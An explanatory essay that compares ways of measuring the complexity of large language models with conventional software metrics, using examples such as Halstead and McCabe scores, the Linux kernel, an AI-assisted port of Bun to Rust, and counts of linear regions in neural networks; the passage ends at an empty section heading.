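# Measuring the complexity of large neural networks and comparing them with conventional software

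## The claim and what it could mean

A large language model is a computer system that continues text. It estimates what is likely to come next from the words so far, and by repeating that step it can answer questions, translate or write programs. No programmer writes down how it should do these things. Its behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, which an automatic process called training adjusts until the system predicts text well. In conventional software, source code written by a person or a machine specifies what the program does. Software engineers have measured the complexity of such programs since the 1970s, mostly by counting things in the code. A language model has little code to count, so researchers have tried other measures, from counting its numbers to estimating how far they could be compressed. These measures often disagree, partly because they measure different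 properties that are all called complexity.

### Altman's remark

In March 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke to Lex Fridman for episode 367 of Fridman's podcast. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, the week before. In the chapter on neural network size, after some joking about rumours of GPT-4's size, Altman repeated something he had heard.

In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman began with a hedge ("in some sense") and said that someone had made the claim to him that morning and he had thought "this might be right". The claim was "This is the most complex software object humanity has yet produced." He immediately added that "it will be trivial in a couple of decades", when "kind of anyone can do it". He then marvelled at the complexity, relative to anything people had done before, that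 "goes into producing this one set of numbers". A machine-made transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman*, has the same wording. Altman did not name the person he was quoting or give a measure of complexity.

Altman makes two claims here and shifts from one to the other. "The most complex software object" describes a finished thing, while what "goes into producing" it is the work of making it. The complexity of the two can differ a great deal. The forecast in the middle fits comfortably only with the claim about the work, because the numbers that make up GPT-4 will be the same in twenty years even if making such a model has become trivial by then.

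The rest of the conversation suggests that the claim refers to the work of making GPT-4. A few minutes earlier, Fridman had asked what separated GPT-4 from its predecessor, and Altman answered that it was "hundreds of complicated things", including how the company collects and cleans its data, runs the training and designs the network. He gave less importance to size, comparing the race for more parameters (the numbers inside the model) to the old race for more gigahertz in processors, which buyers eventually stopped caring about. The Singju Post attributes that comparison to Fridman, but the speaker goes on to talk about OpenAI as "we", so it must be Altman's.

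Fridman then widened the claim, suggesting that the complexity includes the whole history of civilization that built the technology and wrote the text on the internet. Altman narrowed this to the text people have produced, "which is somewhat different". Counting all of civilization would make a spreadsheet look very complex too, because every program rests on centuries of mathematics and decades of work on chips and compilers. GPT-4 does differ from a spreadsheet in that it was made directly from the text. But even Altman's version needs care, because the amount of text used is different from the amount that affected the model's final numbers.

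A fair comparison must also use the same kind of measure on both sides. GPT-4's parameters can be compared with an operating system's code, or the labour behind GPT-4 with the labour behind the operating system, but comparing the labour behind GPT-4 with the operating system's code would tell us nothing. Complexity is also separate from usefulness. A year later, Altman told Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" and that he expected people would soon look back on it as they already did on GPT-3 (Morris, 2024). His standard for a good model had changed, although GPT-4 was as complex as before in most senses of the word.

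### What a language model consists of

The "one set of numbers" is a file. Each number in it is a parameter, or weight. The term "weight" comes from the picture of a neural network as many simple units with connections between them. *AI and the End of Programming* explains that training adjusts the strength of those connections. A parameter means very little on its own. It is a multiplier, such as 0.013, that the computation applies to another number.

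A file of weights does nothing until a program, called the inference code, reads it. The inference code takes in the user's text, does arithmetic on it using the weights, and returns the output. It is conventional software, and fairly short, because it repeats the same few operations with different weights.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer (the T in GPT). A transformer turns text into a prediction roughly as follows.

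1. The code cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries.
2. For each token it looks up a row of parameters, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This list, a vector, is the model's starting representation of the token.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer a step called attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it. In a sentence about a dog that lost its collar, the position of "its" can take something from the vector for "dog". A second step then transforms each vector separately. Both steps consist mainly of multiplying vectors by large tables of parameters.
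4. After the last layer the code turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
5. The code picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again.

Where do the weights come from? At the outset they are random, and the predictions are worthless. The training code feeds the network a batch of text and checks how much probability the network gave to each token that actually came next. The error it computes is the loss. For a language model the loss is the average surprise at the next token:

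L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens in the batch. If the model gave the right token a probability of one in four, the surprise is 2 bits. If it gave 90 per cent, the surprise is about 0.15 bits. A network that spreads its bets evenly over 50,000 tokens scores about 15.6 bits every time. The training code then works out, for each parameter, whether nudging it up or down would reduce the loss, nudges all of them slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Over a full training run it does this a great many times.

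A model has learned a lot after this process, but Altman described it to Fridman as hard to use. OpenAI therefore trained it further on human judgements. In the simplest version, raters choose the better of two outputs, and further training pushes the model towards what they prefer. Altman said that this takes remarkably little data. It changes the values of the numbers in the model's file without changing how many there are.

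The name "GPT-4" could refer to the weights alone, to the weights with the inference code, which is the minimum needed to run the model, or to the service people used in ChatGPT, with its interface and content moderation tools. All three depend on the training code and data, which a user never needs. Altman's phrase "software object" would cover any of these, but "this one set of numbers" covers only the weights.

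### Five things complexity can mean

Scientists who study complex systems have not settled on a definition either. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249* that his supervisor, Heinz Pagels, asked him in the 1980s to find a mathematical measure of complexity. Lloyd wondered whether the word might just mean whatever is hard to measure. In the library, he found that almost every field had a measure that worked well for its own purposes but was hard to use elsewhere. He then gave a talk on 31 measures of complexity. His later published list has about 42, according to Complexity Explorer, a site that teaches the subject.

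Lloyd grouped the measures under three questions, which *Three Perspectives on Complexity* (2016) repeats: how hard is the thing to describe, how hard is it to create, and what is its degree of organization? For comparing a neural network with a program, it helps to divide complexity a little more finely, into five senses.

Size is the number of parts a thing has, or the number of bits needed to store it. We can measure a program's size in lines of code and a network's in parameters. Size is easy to count but can be a misleading measure of complexity, since a heap of sand has far more parts than a watch but is simpler.

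Control structure is the pattern of branches, loops and jumps that determines what a process does next. Describing it answers a narrow version of Lloyd's question about organization. Programmers care about control structure because every branch adds a case to test.

Complexity can mean the length of a thing's shortest description, which is the shortest program that reproduces it exactly. Mathematicians call this length its Kolmogorov complexity. Lloyd gives the example of a string of a billion ones, which a one-line program can print. A billion coin flips have no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the whole list. By this measure, the coin flips are about as complex as a string of that length can be, which is not what most people mean by "complex".

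The work needed to produce something includes labour, money, computing time and materials. *Complex systems* (2016), a survey of the field, lists cost under Lloyd's question about creation, alongside some more theoretical measures. One of these is logical depth, proposed by the computer scientist Charles Bennett. It measures how long the shortest program for an object, or one nearly as short, takes to run. The first billion digits of pi are deep because they come from a short program that needs many steps. The billion ones and the coin flips are both shallow. Lloyd and Pagels proposed a physical counterpart, thermodynamic depth, which counts the resources that nature or people used up in producing the actual object. By that measure a bacterium's metabolism is enormously complex, because billions of years of evolution went into it. Thermodynamic depth is close to what Altman was marvelling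 at, but it has the same problem as Fridman's version of the claim, because someone has to decide when to start counting.

The fifth sense of complexity, and perhaps the most natural, is the effort needed to understand a system. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) starts from the observation that complexity has something to do with our ability to understand a system. But that effort depends on who is looking and with what tools. Fridman asked Altman how well OpenAI understood what GPT-4 had learned. Altman thought the company was making progress, but he answered "Certainly not" on whether it could always explain why the model did one thing and not another.

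These senses can rank the same two things differently, as a telephone directory and an income tax form show. The directory of a large city runs to a thousand pages but has almost no control structure, since the reader only finds a name and reads the number. Its shortest description is also long, because no rule generates people's telephone numbers, although the alphabetical order and repeated surnames allow a little compression. Anyone can understand it in a minute. The tax form fills two pages, but half its lines direct the reader elsewhere (if line 12 is larger than line 9, go to schedule B), and many educated adults pay someone to fill it in. The directory is more complex by size and shortest description, while the form is much more complex by control structure and effort to understand. The directory also takes far more work to produce, unless one counts the years a legislature spent debating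 the tax rules.

A language model probably contains something of both. Altman told Fridman he suspected that too much processing power was going into using the model as a database instead of a "reasoning engine". Memorized facts are like entries in the directory, in that they take up room and each is simple. A procedure for adding two numbers, say, is more like the form, and it might be intricate while using few parameters. We can't distinguish the two by counting parameters, since a parameter takes up the same space whatever it is for.

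Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 through a ChatGPT subscription and through an interface for other companies' software. OpenAI kept the weights to itself, so outsiders could not inspect the model directly. Its technical report left out the size of the model, the hardware, the amount of computation, and how the company had built the dataset (a reader quoted this passage in the comments under Scott Aaronson's *On overexcitable children*). Anyone outside OpenAI who wants to quantify the claim therefore has to measure other models, whose developers have published the weights, and draw inferences about GPT-4 from them.

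## How the complexity of conventional software is measured

Conventional software is easier to measure than GPT-4, since anyone who has a program's source code can do it in a few minutes. The best-known measures are the number of lines, a set of formulas that Maurice Halstead published in 1977, and the cyclomatic complexity that Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. This short function, written in the language Python, is enough to compute all of them:

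```
def count_passes(scores, limit):
    passes = 0
    for s in scores:
        if s >= limit:
            passes = passes + 1
    if passes == 0:
        print("none")
    return passes
```

The function goes through a list of exam scores, counts those that reach the pass mark, prints "none" if none do, and returns the count. It contains one loop and two conditions.

### Lines, words and branches

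The function has 8 lines of code. The usual count, physical lines, leaves out blank lines and comments. Some tools count statements, called logical lines, instead because layout is partly a matter of taste. In C, a loop that prints a greeting a hundred times can fit on one line or spread over four, but it has two statements either way. The count also depends on the language. A program that prints "hello, world" takes one line in BASIC and six in COBOL. Line counts are therefore useful for distinguishing a 10,000-line program from a 100,000-line one, but nearly useless for distinguishing 20,000 lines from 21,000.

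Halstead treated a program as a string of words of two kinds. Operators do something, and operands are the variables and constants they act on. Tools differ in what they count. Here "for ... in" is one operator, and the header line, punctuation and indentation don't count. That gives

- 8 distinct operators (n₁): =, for-in, if, >=, +, ==, print, return
- 7 distinct operands (n₂): passes, 0, s, scores, limit, 1, "none"
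- 10 operators in total (N₁)
- 13 operands in total (N₂)

The vocabulary n is 8 + 7 = 15 words, and the length N is 10 + 13 = 23. Halstead's main formulas are:

Volume: V = N × log₂ n = 23 × log₂ 15 ≈ 89.9 bits

Difficulty: D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂) = (8 / 2) × (13 / 7) ≈ 7.4

Effort: E = D × V ≈ 668

Volume is the number of bits needed to write down 23 words when each comes from a list of 15 and takes the same number of bits. Difficulty rises when a program uses more kinds of operator and when it reuses the same operands more often. Halstead thought he could convert effort into time by dividing it by the number of elementary judgements the mind makes per second. He took the idea of such a limit from the psychologist John Stroud and set the number at 18. By this estimate, a programmer needs 37 seconds to write the function. His formula V / 3000 gives the expected number of bugs, here 0.03.

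McCabe ignored the words and looked at the routes through the program. To compute his measure, we draw a control-flow graph, with a node for each step and an arrow (an edge) wherever one step can follow another. The function has seven nodes:

1. set passes to 0
2. check whether the list has another score
3. compare the score with the limit
4. add one
5. compare passes with 0
6. print "none"
7. return

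The edges are 1→2, 2→3, 2→5, 3→4, 3→2, 4→2, 5→6, 5→7 and 6→7, nine in all. The formula for a single function is

M = edges − nodes + 2 = 9 − 7 + 2 = 4

A shortcut for well-structured code is to count the decisions and add one. The loop and the two conditions make three decisions, so M is 4. A condition with two parts, such as "if a and b", counts as two decisions.

The 4 is the number of linearly independent paths. We can describe any run of the function by counting how many times it uses each edge. A set of runs is independent if no run's counts can be produced by adding and subtracting the counts of the others. For this graph, the largest such set has four runs. One such set comes from running the function on an empty list, a list with one failing score, a list with one passing score and a list with two passing scores. McCabe proposed writing one test for each path in such a set. Fewer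 tests can be enough to take every branch both ways. For this function, an empty list and a list with one passing and one failing score are enough. Covering every possible path would take an unlimited number of tests, since the loop can repeat any number of times.

McCabe advised programmers to split any module that scored above 10. In later guidance, the American standards institute NIST kept that limit but allowed limits as high as 15 in some circumstances, and asked for a written explanation when a module exceeded the limit.

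### Coupling

Lines, volume and cyclomatic complexity all describe the code inside a function, but many of the problems in a large program come from the connections between its parts. For example, changing how one module stores dates can stop another from printing invoices. Coupling is the degree to which modules depend on each other. In 1994, Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer proposed measuring it by counting, for each class (a bundle of data with the functions that work on it), the other classes that it uses or that use it.

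Sallie Henry and Dennis Kafura had published a more elaborate formula in 1981:

length × (fan-in × fan-out)²

Information-flow complexity is a procedure's length multiplied by the square of its fan-in times its fan-out. Fan-in is the number of flows of information into the procedure plus the number of data structures it reads. Fan-out is the number of flows out of it plus the number of data structures it changes. Because of the square, the score grows faster with connections than with length. A 20-line procedure with a fan-in of 3 and a fan-out of 2 scores 20 × (3 × 2)² = 720. Doubling its fan-out without changing its length raises the score to 2,880.

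### What the measures predict

Managers wanted line counts mainly to forecast labour. Barry Boehm's Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, gives a formula for small teams doing familiar work:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent makes the formula's estimate per line slightly higher for large programs than for small ones. Longer programs do take more work when people write the code, so the formula has some basis. Line count is a poorer guide to what a program can do, and an even poorer guide to which programmers are doing good work. In 1982 Apple's managers asked programmers to report each week how many lines they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten a piece of graphics code to run six times faster in 2,000 fewer lines, so he entered −2,000, and after a few weeks the managers stopped asking him for the number.

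Long modules have more bugs, so any measure that grows with length will seem to predict defects. The useful test is whether the measure improves a prediction based on length alone. Studies that compare modules of similar size disagree, and many find no link between cyclomatic complexity and defects.

Martin Shepperd reviewed the theory and published experiments behind McCabe's cyclomatic complexity measure in *A Critique of Cyclomatic Complexity as a Software Metric* (1988). He concluded that for a large class of software the measure was no more than a proxy for lines of code, which often predicted better. In *Cyclomatic Complexity and Lines of Code* (2009), Jay and colleagues tested the relationship on more than 1.2 million randomly chosen C, C++ and Java source files from the code-hosting site SourceForge. Line count alone accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the variation in cyclomatic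 complexity, and they concluded that the measure had no explanatory power of its own.

That seems too strong, because they measured whole files. A file with twice as many functions will usually have about twice the lines and twice the branches, so the two numbers rise together even though a single function can have many lines and few branches. Landman and colleagues (2016) looked at millions of individual Java and C functions, found only a moderate correlation, and argued that cyclomatic complexity was worth measuring separately. Our example supports this, since eight lines of plain assignments would score 1, while the exam function scores 4. For a whole codebase, though, total cyclomatic complexity probably adds little to a line count unless the code is unusual.

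In *Evaluating Software Complexity Measures* (1988), Elaine Weyuker listed nine properties that a good measure should have and checked four measures against them: statement count, cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's effort and a measure of data flow. Under the more modest properties, renaming variables should not change the score, and adding code should never lower it. The more demanding ones require that the order of statements sometimes affect the score, and that two pieces of code sometimes score higher together than the sum of their separate scores, because they interact.

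None of the four measures had all nine properties. Cyclomatic complexity gives every program without a branch a score of 1, however long it is. It also does not measure interaction between programs. When one program runs after another, their combined score is the sum of their scores minus one, whatever they do to each other's data.

Halstead's effort breaks the rule that adding code should not lower a program's measured complexity. Suppose a program has ten kinds of operator, uses them 100 times in total, and applies them to a single variable that appears 100 times. Its difficulty is 500 and its effort is about 346,000. If five new variables are added, each appearing once, with five more uses of the old operators, the average operand appears 17.5 times instead of 100. Difficulty then falls to 87.5 and effort to 73,500.

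A measure can have all nine of Weyuker's properties and still be of no practical use, as Cherniavsky and Smith (1991) showed by constructing one. The list is more useful for ruling out measures than for choosing one.

Watching people read code tests more directly whether the measures capture difficulty. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021), Peitek and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 participants as they worked out what short pieces of code did. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which brain regions are active. The researchers then compared 41 code metrics with the participants' brain activity, their performance, and how hard they had found each piece. The metrics explained the difficulty only to a limited degree. Code length correlated with the demand on attention, and vocabulary size (Halstead's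 n) with the load on working memory. Results from 19 people and a few short snippets are limited evidence about reading a large program, where much of the work is finding the relevant code. But they do suggest that Halstead was right to count distinct words.

### How large codebases get

The Linux kernel, the core program that manages the hardware in a Linux computer, is one of the largest programs whose source code anyone can download. On 1 November 2026, just before the first test release of version 7.4, it had 41,605,120 lines, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. About 31.4 million were code, and the rest were comments and blank lines.

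The number of lines counted in a program depends on the tool used. The Linux blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four tools on the same copy of an earlier kernel version and got totals from 40.4 million to 43.2 million. The lowest came from cloc, the program Phoronix uses, which by default skips about two million lines in files that describe hardware to the kernel. The highest came from a tool that counts every line in every file.

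One of the four tools, scc, also estimates cyclomatic complexity by counting the keywords and symbols that usually mark a branch. It found about 2.7 million in the whole kernel, very unevenly spread. The main C files have one branch for roughly every 8 lines of code, while the header files, which mostly hold definitions, have one for every 127. The hardware description files have 36 branches in 1.7 million lines. A good deal of the kernel is thus closer to a long list of entries than to a set of conditional instructions. The driver for AMD's graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines, and sk notes that many of them are generated lists of the chips' internal registers.

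COCOMO gives a line of generated register definitions the same weight as a line of memory management code that took someone a week to get right. Using this formula, scc estimated that the kernel would cost $1.47 billion to develop, corresponding to nearly 11,000 person-years of work.

*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) reports that Google's repository, a shared store of code and its history, held about two billion lines in nine million source files as of January 2015. It took up 86 terabytes and recorded about 35 million commits, or saved sets of changes. According to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, the Linux kernel did not reach 20 million lines until mid-2015, so Google had around a hundred times as much code. But the repository held most of the company's software, and nobody ran it all as one program.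 Whether it counts as a single "software object" depends on how much weight one gives to the code its programs share.

### The port of Bun

Cost formulas like COCOMO assume that people write the code. That was never quite true, as AMD's register lists show, and language models have made it much less true. Linux 7.4 received 19,671 commits during the period for collecting changes, compared with the usual 15,000 or so. It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, attributes the increase mainly to AI tools, though he says developers often end up rewriting the patches those tools suggest.

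Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes several tools for JavaScript developers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reports that AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. (An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running programs.) The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines.

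Sumner wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because it kept crashing and leaking memory, and Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. He first spent about three hours talking to Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce a guide for translating each Zig pattern. After a trial on three files, he had copies of Claude translate all 1,448, with about 64 running at once at the peak. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others saw only the result and looked for errors, and another made the corrections. Together they wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. It produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies fixed one component at a time. They then worked through the failures in Bun's existing tests, over 60,000 of them on Linux, until every test passed on six combinations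 of operating system and processor.

Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year by hand. Instead, one engineer supervised it, which by his estimate reduced the human time about a hundredfold. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It included 690 million tokens of output, or nearly 700 for each line the change added. Much of the effort had moved from people to machines, and a line count doesn't measure the effort of either.

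The comparison is uncertain because Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, and because nobody tried the port by hand. Still, three engineer-years is not an unreasonable guess. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a common pattern in which a team plans nine months for a rewrite and, with luck, finishes in eighteen, because the old program keeps changing. Security reviews and repairs also continued for weeks after day eleven, and the translation had introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. There is some outside evidence that the result works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of Bun's Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

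One of the 19 bugs shows how little the text of a program can reveal. A line in the Zig code checked a condition and also updated a list as part of the check. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users receive, so the list was no longer updated. Line count, volume and cyclomatic complexity would be nearly the same for both versions.

The more serious objection is that a port is unusually easy to automate. The old program already settled what the new one should do, and the tests, which are written in a third language, worked on both. Paul Dix, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, grants that the agents had an "oracle to compare against" but thinks that stressing this undersells the result, since people can build ways to check other software too. He may be right, but Bun's tests had taken years to build, so the port does not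 show that a new program of half a million lines now takes 11 days.

Sumner's translation of Zig code into Rust shows that the length of a program can be almost unrelated to the labour of writing it. The Rust code came to about 780,000 lines by July, well above the Zig total, although Sumner had asked for a mechanical translation and the compiled program had become smaller. The time a person needs to read the code still grows with its length. Sumner read a lot of it beside the Zig original, and for the rest he relied on the tests and on the agents that reviewed each other's work.

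## Applying software metrics to a language model

Line count, volume and cyclomatic complexity all require source code, and three things could count as a language model's source code. The most obvious is the inference code. Another is the weights, if they are written out as instructions instead of stored as a table of numbers. The third is the training code together with the data, since these determine the weights. Depending on the choice, the same model can be as small as a student exercise or as large as any program ever written.

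### The inference code

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote *llama2.c*, a well-known minimal example of code for running models with the same design as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. The inference code is a single C file that needs only a compiler. Karpathy describes it as about 700 lines long, though a later count was 973. Even by that count, the Linux kernel has about 32,000 times as much code.

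The program can be much shorter. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) fits all the code needed to run GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into less than two typed pages. The transformer takes about 600 bytes, and the code that loads the vocabulary and splits text into tokens takes about 700.

Carlini's program runs all four sizes of GPT-2 without any change to its code. It identifies the size from the name of the weights file and calculates the model's dimensions with a few short formulas. The smallest model has 12 layers, represents each token with 768 numbers, and has about 124 million parameters. The largest has 48 layers, uses 1,600 numbers per token, and has about 1.56 billion parameters.

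The reason is that the layers all do the same thing with different weights, so the program needs only a loop. In outline it looks like this:

```
for layer in range(n_layers):
    x = x + attention(x, weights[layer])
    x = x + feed_forward(x, weights[layer])
```

A loop counts as one decision whether it runs 12 times or 120, so these lines have a cyclomatic complexity of 2 for a model of any depth. The width of the layers doesn't affect the count either, because the multiplication routine loops over however many rows and columns the matrix has. The number of weights in the layers grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width, so a model with ten times as many layers, each ten times as wide, has about a thousand times as many weights. In *run.c*, a version of Karpathy's file adapted for the later Llama 3, the width and the number of layers are two integers in a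 short list of settings. Scaling the model up this way would change those two integers but not the control structure.

Carlini's code has a few real branches, but they have little to do with language. His loop over the layers uses "if" statements only to find the right layer, because the weights file stores the layers in alphabetical order, with layer 10 before layer 2.

Companies that serve a model to millions of people use far more code than this because they have to split the model over many chips and answer many users at once. Karpathy's later program, *microgpt*, trains and runs a tiny GPT in about 200 lines of Python, as Julio explains in *Demystifying AI*. In a comment at the top of the program, Karpathy calls it the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." Newer designs add some steps, such as choosing which parts of the network to use for each token, but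 Karpathy is right that most of the extra code affects the speed of the answer and has little effect on its content.

A language model's inference code can fit in 200 lines because nearly everything the model has learned is stored in its weights. Most conventional programs would lose much of what they can do if they were cut to that length. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would turn the model's output into gibberish but leave every code metric unchanged.

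### The weights as code

To include the weights, one can unroll the network, which means writing out each calculation with its numbers in place. A neuron is one of the simple units in the network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, unrolled into Python:

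```
def network(x, y):
    a = x - y
    b = x + y - 10
    if a < 0:
        a = 0
    if b < 0:
        b = 0
    return a + 2 * b
```

There are two decisions, so the cyclomatic complexity is 3. But each neuron can be on (positive) or off (zero), which gives four combinations, and the function follows a different formula in each:

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
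| on | off | x − y |
| off | on | 2x + 2y − 20 |
| on | on | 3x + y − 20 |

These are four regions of a graph with axes x and y, separated by two straight lines.

McCabe's score of 3 makes some sense here, because the last formula in the table is the sum of the two above it and so can be worked out from the first three. The same holds for any network with a single layer of ReLU neurons, because each neuron makes a separate contribution to the output. It does not hold once there is a second layer, because a neuron's contribution then depends on which neurons before it are on. Cyclomatic complexity does not account for that dependence, and gives an unrolled network with N neurons a score of N + 1 however the neurons are arranged.

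### Linear regions

Mathematicians have a measure that does take account of the arrangement. A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network follows a single linear formula. The example has four. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how many a network can have. With one layer of n neurons and d inputs, the maximum is

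C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two neurons with two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Three neurons give 7, not 8, because three straight lines cannot cut a plane into more than seven pieces. Twenty neurons give 211. The limit for any network with N neurons is 2^N, since each is either on or off, and for 20 neurons that would be about a million.

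Depth lets a network get far beyond 211. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to folding a sheet of paper. If a layer computes the absolute value of x, every later layer receives the same input for 3 and −3, as if the number line were folded at zero. A cut through folded paper appears in several places when the paper is opened, and a boundary that a later layer draws likewise appears once in every fold. With more layers, the folds multiply. Matus Telgarsky constructs a sawtooth curve with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 neurons. For n = 20, that is over a million teeth from 64 neurons, while the cyclomatic complexity of the unrolled code would be 65.

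These results, which made linear regions seem to explain why deep networks work so well, are about the most regions a network could have, with weights chosen for the purpose. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied how many regions networks have in practice. They proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the inputs is proportional to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. Along such a line, the sum inside a typical neuron crosses zero only a few times, so each neuron adds only a few boundaries. Telgarsky's sawtooth needs every neuron's sum to cross zero many times at the right places. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the sawtooth network's weights, most of the teeth disappeared.

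Montúfar and colleagues argued that their counts were not limited to isolated settings of the weights, because a small enough change to the weights never destroys a region. Both results can be true, since "small enough" may be very small, and they acknowledged that the chance of picking such weights at random might be tiny.

Training could still have found those weights, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits in 784-pixel images and counted the regions exactly, layer by layer, instead of estimating from samples. Along lines through the training images, the number of regions started very close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its starting value throughout. They also counted regions on a flat slice through three images and found on the order of 40,000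 in a network with three layers of 64 neurons, roughly the square of the number of neurons.

Maybe digits are too easy to need many regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, therefore trained networks on corrupted and random data, which a network can only memorize and where extra regions should help. The count still stayed close to its starting value. This second study counts activation regions, meaning sets of inputs with the same neurons on and off. There are at least as many of these as linear regions, and usually about the same number. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, the average number per unit of volume is at most

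(T × N)^d / d!

where T is a constant that depends on how steeply the neurons respond and how their biases are spread. Depth does not appear in the formula, although it can affect T. Later work supports the general picture. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) found that depth increases the maximum exponentially, but that the average along a line has a limit in which depth counts no more than width does. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments even suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

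The results show that depth adds little on average, but "surprisingly few" can still be an enormous number. The exponent in the formula is the number of inputs, which is 2 for a flat slice but 784 for the whole space of images. The digit network has only 192 neurons, fewer than its inputs, and in that case the limit is 2^192, or about 6 × 10^57, which is no lower than the theoretical maximum.

A more basic problem is that a trained network has about as many regions as it had when its weights were random. Training on digits changed where the regions are and which formula applies in each, but in practice the number of regions mostly reflects the number of neurons.

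It also depends on a detail of the design that barely affects the output. GPT-2 doesn't use ReLU. It uses a smooth curve called GELU, which Carlini writes as a formula with no branch in it:

GELU(z) = z/2 × (1 + tanh(0.7978845 × (z + 0.044715 × z³)))

GELU gives almost exactly 4 for z = 4, 1.95 for z = 2, and almost exactly 0 for z = −4. It never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17. If the two-neuron network uses GELU in place of its "if" statements, the input x = 8, y = 4 produces 7.9 instead of 8. The cyclomatic complexity falls from 3 to 1, and the boundaries between the four regions become gentle bends, so there are no linear regions to count. The difference in output can be made as small as one likes by scaling. Multiplying each sum by a thousand before applying GELU and dividing the result by a thousand afterwards brings the difference below 0.0002.

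A programmer can also remove branches from ordinary code, though less easily than from a network, where the change takes one line. The function that counts exam passes could add the result of the comparison directly, since Python treats "true" as 1. But doing this throughout a large program would soon make it unreadable, and most programs need branches to decide which files to open or which messages to send.

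### The training data as source code

If neither the inference code nor the unrolled weights gives a useful score, perhaps the source code is whatever the developers wrote and edited. Karpathy gave this idea its best-known name in his November 2017 essay "Software 2.0". Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019) summarizes a lecture on the same theme. Software 1.0 is conventional software. In Software 2.0 the program consists of the weights, and training produces them. Training works because a small change to a weight usually changes the behaviour only slightly, whereas changing one character of a C program often stops it from working. Developers spend their time labelling data and maintaining the tools that handle it.

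On this view, training is like compiling. The data is the source code, and the file of weights is the compiled program, which nobody expects to read. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, cites a later talk in which Karpathy described how Tesla had replaced hand-written C++ rules with neural networks for vision. Removing those rules would count as a simplification if measured by lines of code, although the cars still had to recognize the same roads. Karpathy has since added Software 3.0, in which the source code is the prompt, the English instructions a user types to a language model.

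The training code is also short. Karpathy's *llm.c* includes a simple version that trains GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of C. So if the training pipeline is the program, almost all of it is data. This is true even of *microgpt*. Kartones's *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT* shows a run that trains a network with 4,192 parameters on a list of 32,033 names, about 160 for every line of code.

Code metrics give odd results when applied to training data. A list of names has no branches, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1 at most. Halstead's volume is large, at about 15.6 billion bits for a billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Shuffling all the tokens would leave the volume unchanged, but a model trained on the shuffled text would learn little beyond which words are common.

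Training also differs from compiling in how edits to the source affect the result. If a programmer deletes a line of ordinary code, the program may fail, and the compiler or a test will often locate the fault. After one of the 32,033 names is deleted, retraining will change almost every weight slightly, but the names the model produces will look much the same. Deleting every name that starts with Q would visibly change the output, though no single deleted line would be the cause.

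### Entanglement and modularity

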